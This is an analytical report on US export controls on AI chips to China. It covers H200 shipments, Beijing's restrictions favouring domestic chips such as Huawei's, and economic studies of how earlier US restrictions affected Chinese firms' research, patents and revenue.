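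ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong, the obvious place to put them, lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

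By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A reported 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong. That figure is doubtful, but that many chips would provide more computing power than all of China's legal imports since 2020.

Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Beijing seems to be allowing imports of what Chinese designers cannot yet supply and reserving the rest of the market for those designers.

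American approval did not end the grey market. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Prosecutions, growing demand and now Beijing's limits have all contributed to the increase. AsiaOne reports that small numbers of H200s have entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. If Washington had licensed those sales, whoever carried the chips across the border was evading Chinese rules, not American ones.

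Orders for domestic chips kept growing, and Huawei could not fill them all. But the same large customers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the American rules. The cards have a total list price of more than $35 billion, and the order is twice the number of H20s sold in China. Beijing may still block the deliveries, as it discouraged purchases of an earlier card in 2025. The orders nevertheless suggest that these companies would buy Nvidia chips in large numbers again if both governments let them, which supports Dwarkesh Patel's side of his argument with Jensen Huang.

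### Would China have done this anyway?

Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and Alibaba and Baidu were also designing AI chips before the general controls of October 2022, so those controls did not create China's main designers. ABC News dates the rush towards self-sufficiency to 2019, when the United States restricted Huawei. By that account, an earlier American restriction set off the rush.

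Solar power is a useful comparison because the United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells. China came to dominate production of both the cells and the equipment anyway, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Chinese company Naura is a leading supplier of tools to both the solar and chip industries. CSIS attributes China's different results in solar cells and chips mainly to chip tools being harder to make.

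That difficulty also supports the opposite conclusion. A solar manufacturer could try a cheap domestic machine at little risk, but an unreliable tool could ruin whole batches of wafers at a chip factory, so the factory had reason to avoid domestic tools while it could buy foreign ones. *Innovation under Pressure* predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to use domestic machines for half of its tools, which it says was inconceivable in 2022.

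The history of state funding fits this argument fairly well. China's Big Fund had been investing in chips since 2014, with uneven results and several corruption scandals, but this funding alone had not led the best factories to change suppliers. The largest sums came after the October 2022 controls, so it would be wrong to treat them as a wholly separate cause. The fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a separate state venture fund launched in late 2025 is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan, some of it for chips and AI.

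### Was Beijing responding to Washington?

Beijing made its restrictions on buyers much stricter during 2025. The Financial Times reported in October that customs officers were checking ports for Nvidia chips. In November, Reuters reported that the government had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was at an early stage. These measures reduced Nvidia's sales and secured orders for Huawei even where American law allowed Nvidia to sell its chips.

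One argument is that the controls provoked Beijing's measures. Until 2025 Beijing let companies buy H20s in very large numbers, though Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were advising against it, less forcefully than they later did. The stronger pressure began only after Washington showed that it could stop the supply overnight. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. According to the Financial Times, senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and responded by discouraging H20 purchases.

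The timing also fits other explanations. Beijing may have been bargaining for better chips, as Chris McGuire thinks. It may also have waited until it considered domestic chips good enough. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency".

The size of the controls' effect depends on which of these explanations is right. If Beijing was responding to the controls, their effect includes the sales that Beijing blocked, and lifting them will not reverse that effect. If Beijing would have protected its chip designers anyway, the controls mostly made the change happen sooner. The timing of the 2025 measures suggests that Beijing was responding. But China aimed to replace foreign chips before the controls, and it has favoured domestic suppliers in industries where the United States imposed no controls.

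### How much did the AI boom contribute?

Worldwide demand for AI chips helps explain why Chinese designers can sell nearly everything they make and why smuggling pays so well, but it does not explain why Nvidia's share fell, since Chinese designers took share mainly from Nvidia.

Some of that loss could have happened without either government's restrictions. Large cloud companies elsewhere have also reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have the same reasons to do so. Nvidia supplied about 68% of the computing power shipped by the four largest chip designers outside China at the end of 2025. If its share in China had fallen from 95% to 68% instead of to 34%, the drop would have been 27 percentage points, less than half the actual 61.

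This benchmark is rough because the Chinese figures count chips, while the others count computing power. It probably overstates what would have happened anyway, because Google was already making its own chips before 2022, so Nvidia's share elsewhere started lower. The remaining difference reflects both American controls and Beijing's policies.

### What happened when the US restricted goods in 2007?

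Economists have studied how Chinese companies responded to earlier American restrictions, mostly using the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the New York Fed study of American suppliers.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only products in the removed categories, following both groups until 2013.

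Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports of them from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies raised research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patent applications, while their sales fell by about 3%. Most of the increase in innovation came from private companies.

In the same study, patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361% among Chinese companies that supplied the restricted kinds of goods. These suppliers are the closest parallel to Huawei or Cambricon, which sell Chinese companies a substitute for something they can no longer import. But the average supplier started with only about 0.02 such applications a year and rose to 0.09, or roughly one a year for every 11 companies.

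The effect on suppliers may also be exaggerated. Tax records linking suppliers to customers were available only from 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that the same links had existed before 2007. A company that won its customers later by developing a good substitute would be counted as having supplied them all along. The increase in importers' research spending is also less certain than the headline figure suggests, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched companies more closely by size, growth and past research.

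### Why do studies of the Entity List disagree?

Studies of companies on the Entity List have conflicting results. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listed companies spent more on research and applied for more patents. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also reports that research spending rose relative to company size. But a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), *Technological Decoupling?*, found that patents fell. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending.

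*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looked at the companies' finances instead and found that the companies shrank.

| Study | Restricted companies | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | More patents and research spending |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 17% the next year |
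| Cao and colleagues | Patenting companies, mostly listed by 2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and information technology companies, 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private companies, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs 33%, assets 36% |

Part of the conflict comes from measuring research spending as a share of assets. Suppose a company spends 10 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million. If its assets fall to 86 million and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by 16%, although it spends no more on research. Hayakawa and Yang think this explains some of the earlier positive results, because they found that listed companies' assets fell. Albertson and colleagues also found a large fall in assets, which supports this explanation.

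Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the US added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 12% a year, down from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018, so the increase alone doesn't show that the restrictions led Huawei to spend more. It might have spent even more without them. Testing this would require a comparison group, but no company is similar enough to Huawei to make a good comparison.

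The findings on patents are harder to reconcile. Cao and colleagues matched listed companies with others that had similar patent records, and found that the decline in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners did not file fewer patents, and may have filed more. A sample with many internationally connected companies would therefore give a more negative result than a sample of companies that worked mainly within China.

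Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, since a company has less reason to patent in a market where it no longer expects to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad in technologies under American restrictions, and suggests that the shrinking American market was one reason. American applicants' filings in China fell by 12% to 40% compared with filings in unaffected fields.

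Some of the 58% of revenue that Albertson and colleagues estimate listed companies lost may have moved to new, unlisted affiliates under the same owners, which the researchers could not systematically observe. They found no significant effect on the listed companies' solvency, so listing made companies smaller without generally putting them out of business.

Government support makes it harder to attribute any of these results to the controls. Hayakawa and Yang found that the companies under the strictest restrictions received more subsidies after listing, while companies with a better chance of getting licences built up their inventories. If a subsidised company then does more research, the restriction may have caused the increase indirectly, by prompting a subsidy that Chinese taxpayers paid for.

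The studies agree more about suppliers of restricted technology. Cao and colleagues found that patents declined in the restricted fields but rose modestly in the fields whose inventions the restricted fields had drawn on. The increase in suppliers' patents after 2007 also fits the New York Fed study, in which listed companies turned to new Chinese suppliers. But those companies could also buy more from their existing foreign suppliers, whereas the 2007 importers failed to replace most of their American goods from abroad. Restrictions on a product and on a company can have different effects, because a listed company may be able to buy from countries that an American product rule also covers.

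None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 AI chip controls, which affected nearly every large Chinese buyer at once. The studies also measure research, patents and company finances rather than the number of working chips, which depends as much on scarce wafers and memory as on good designs.
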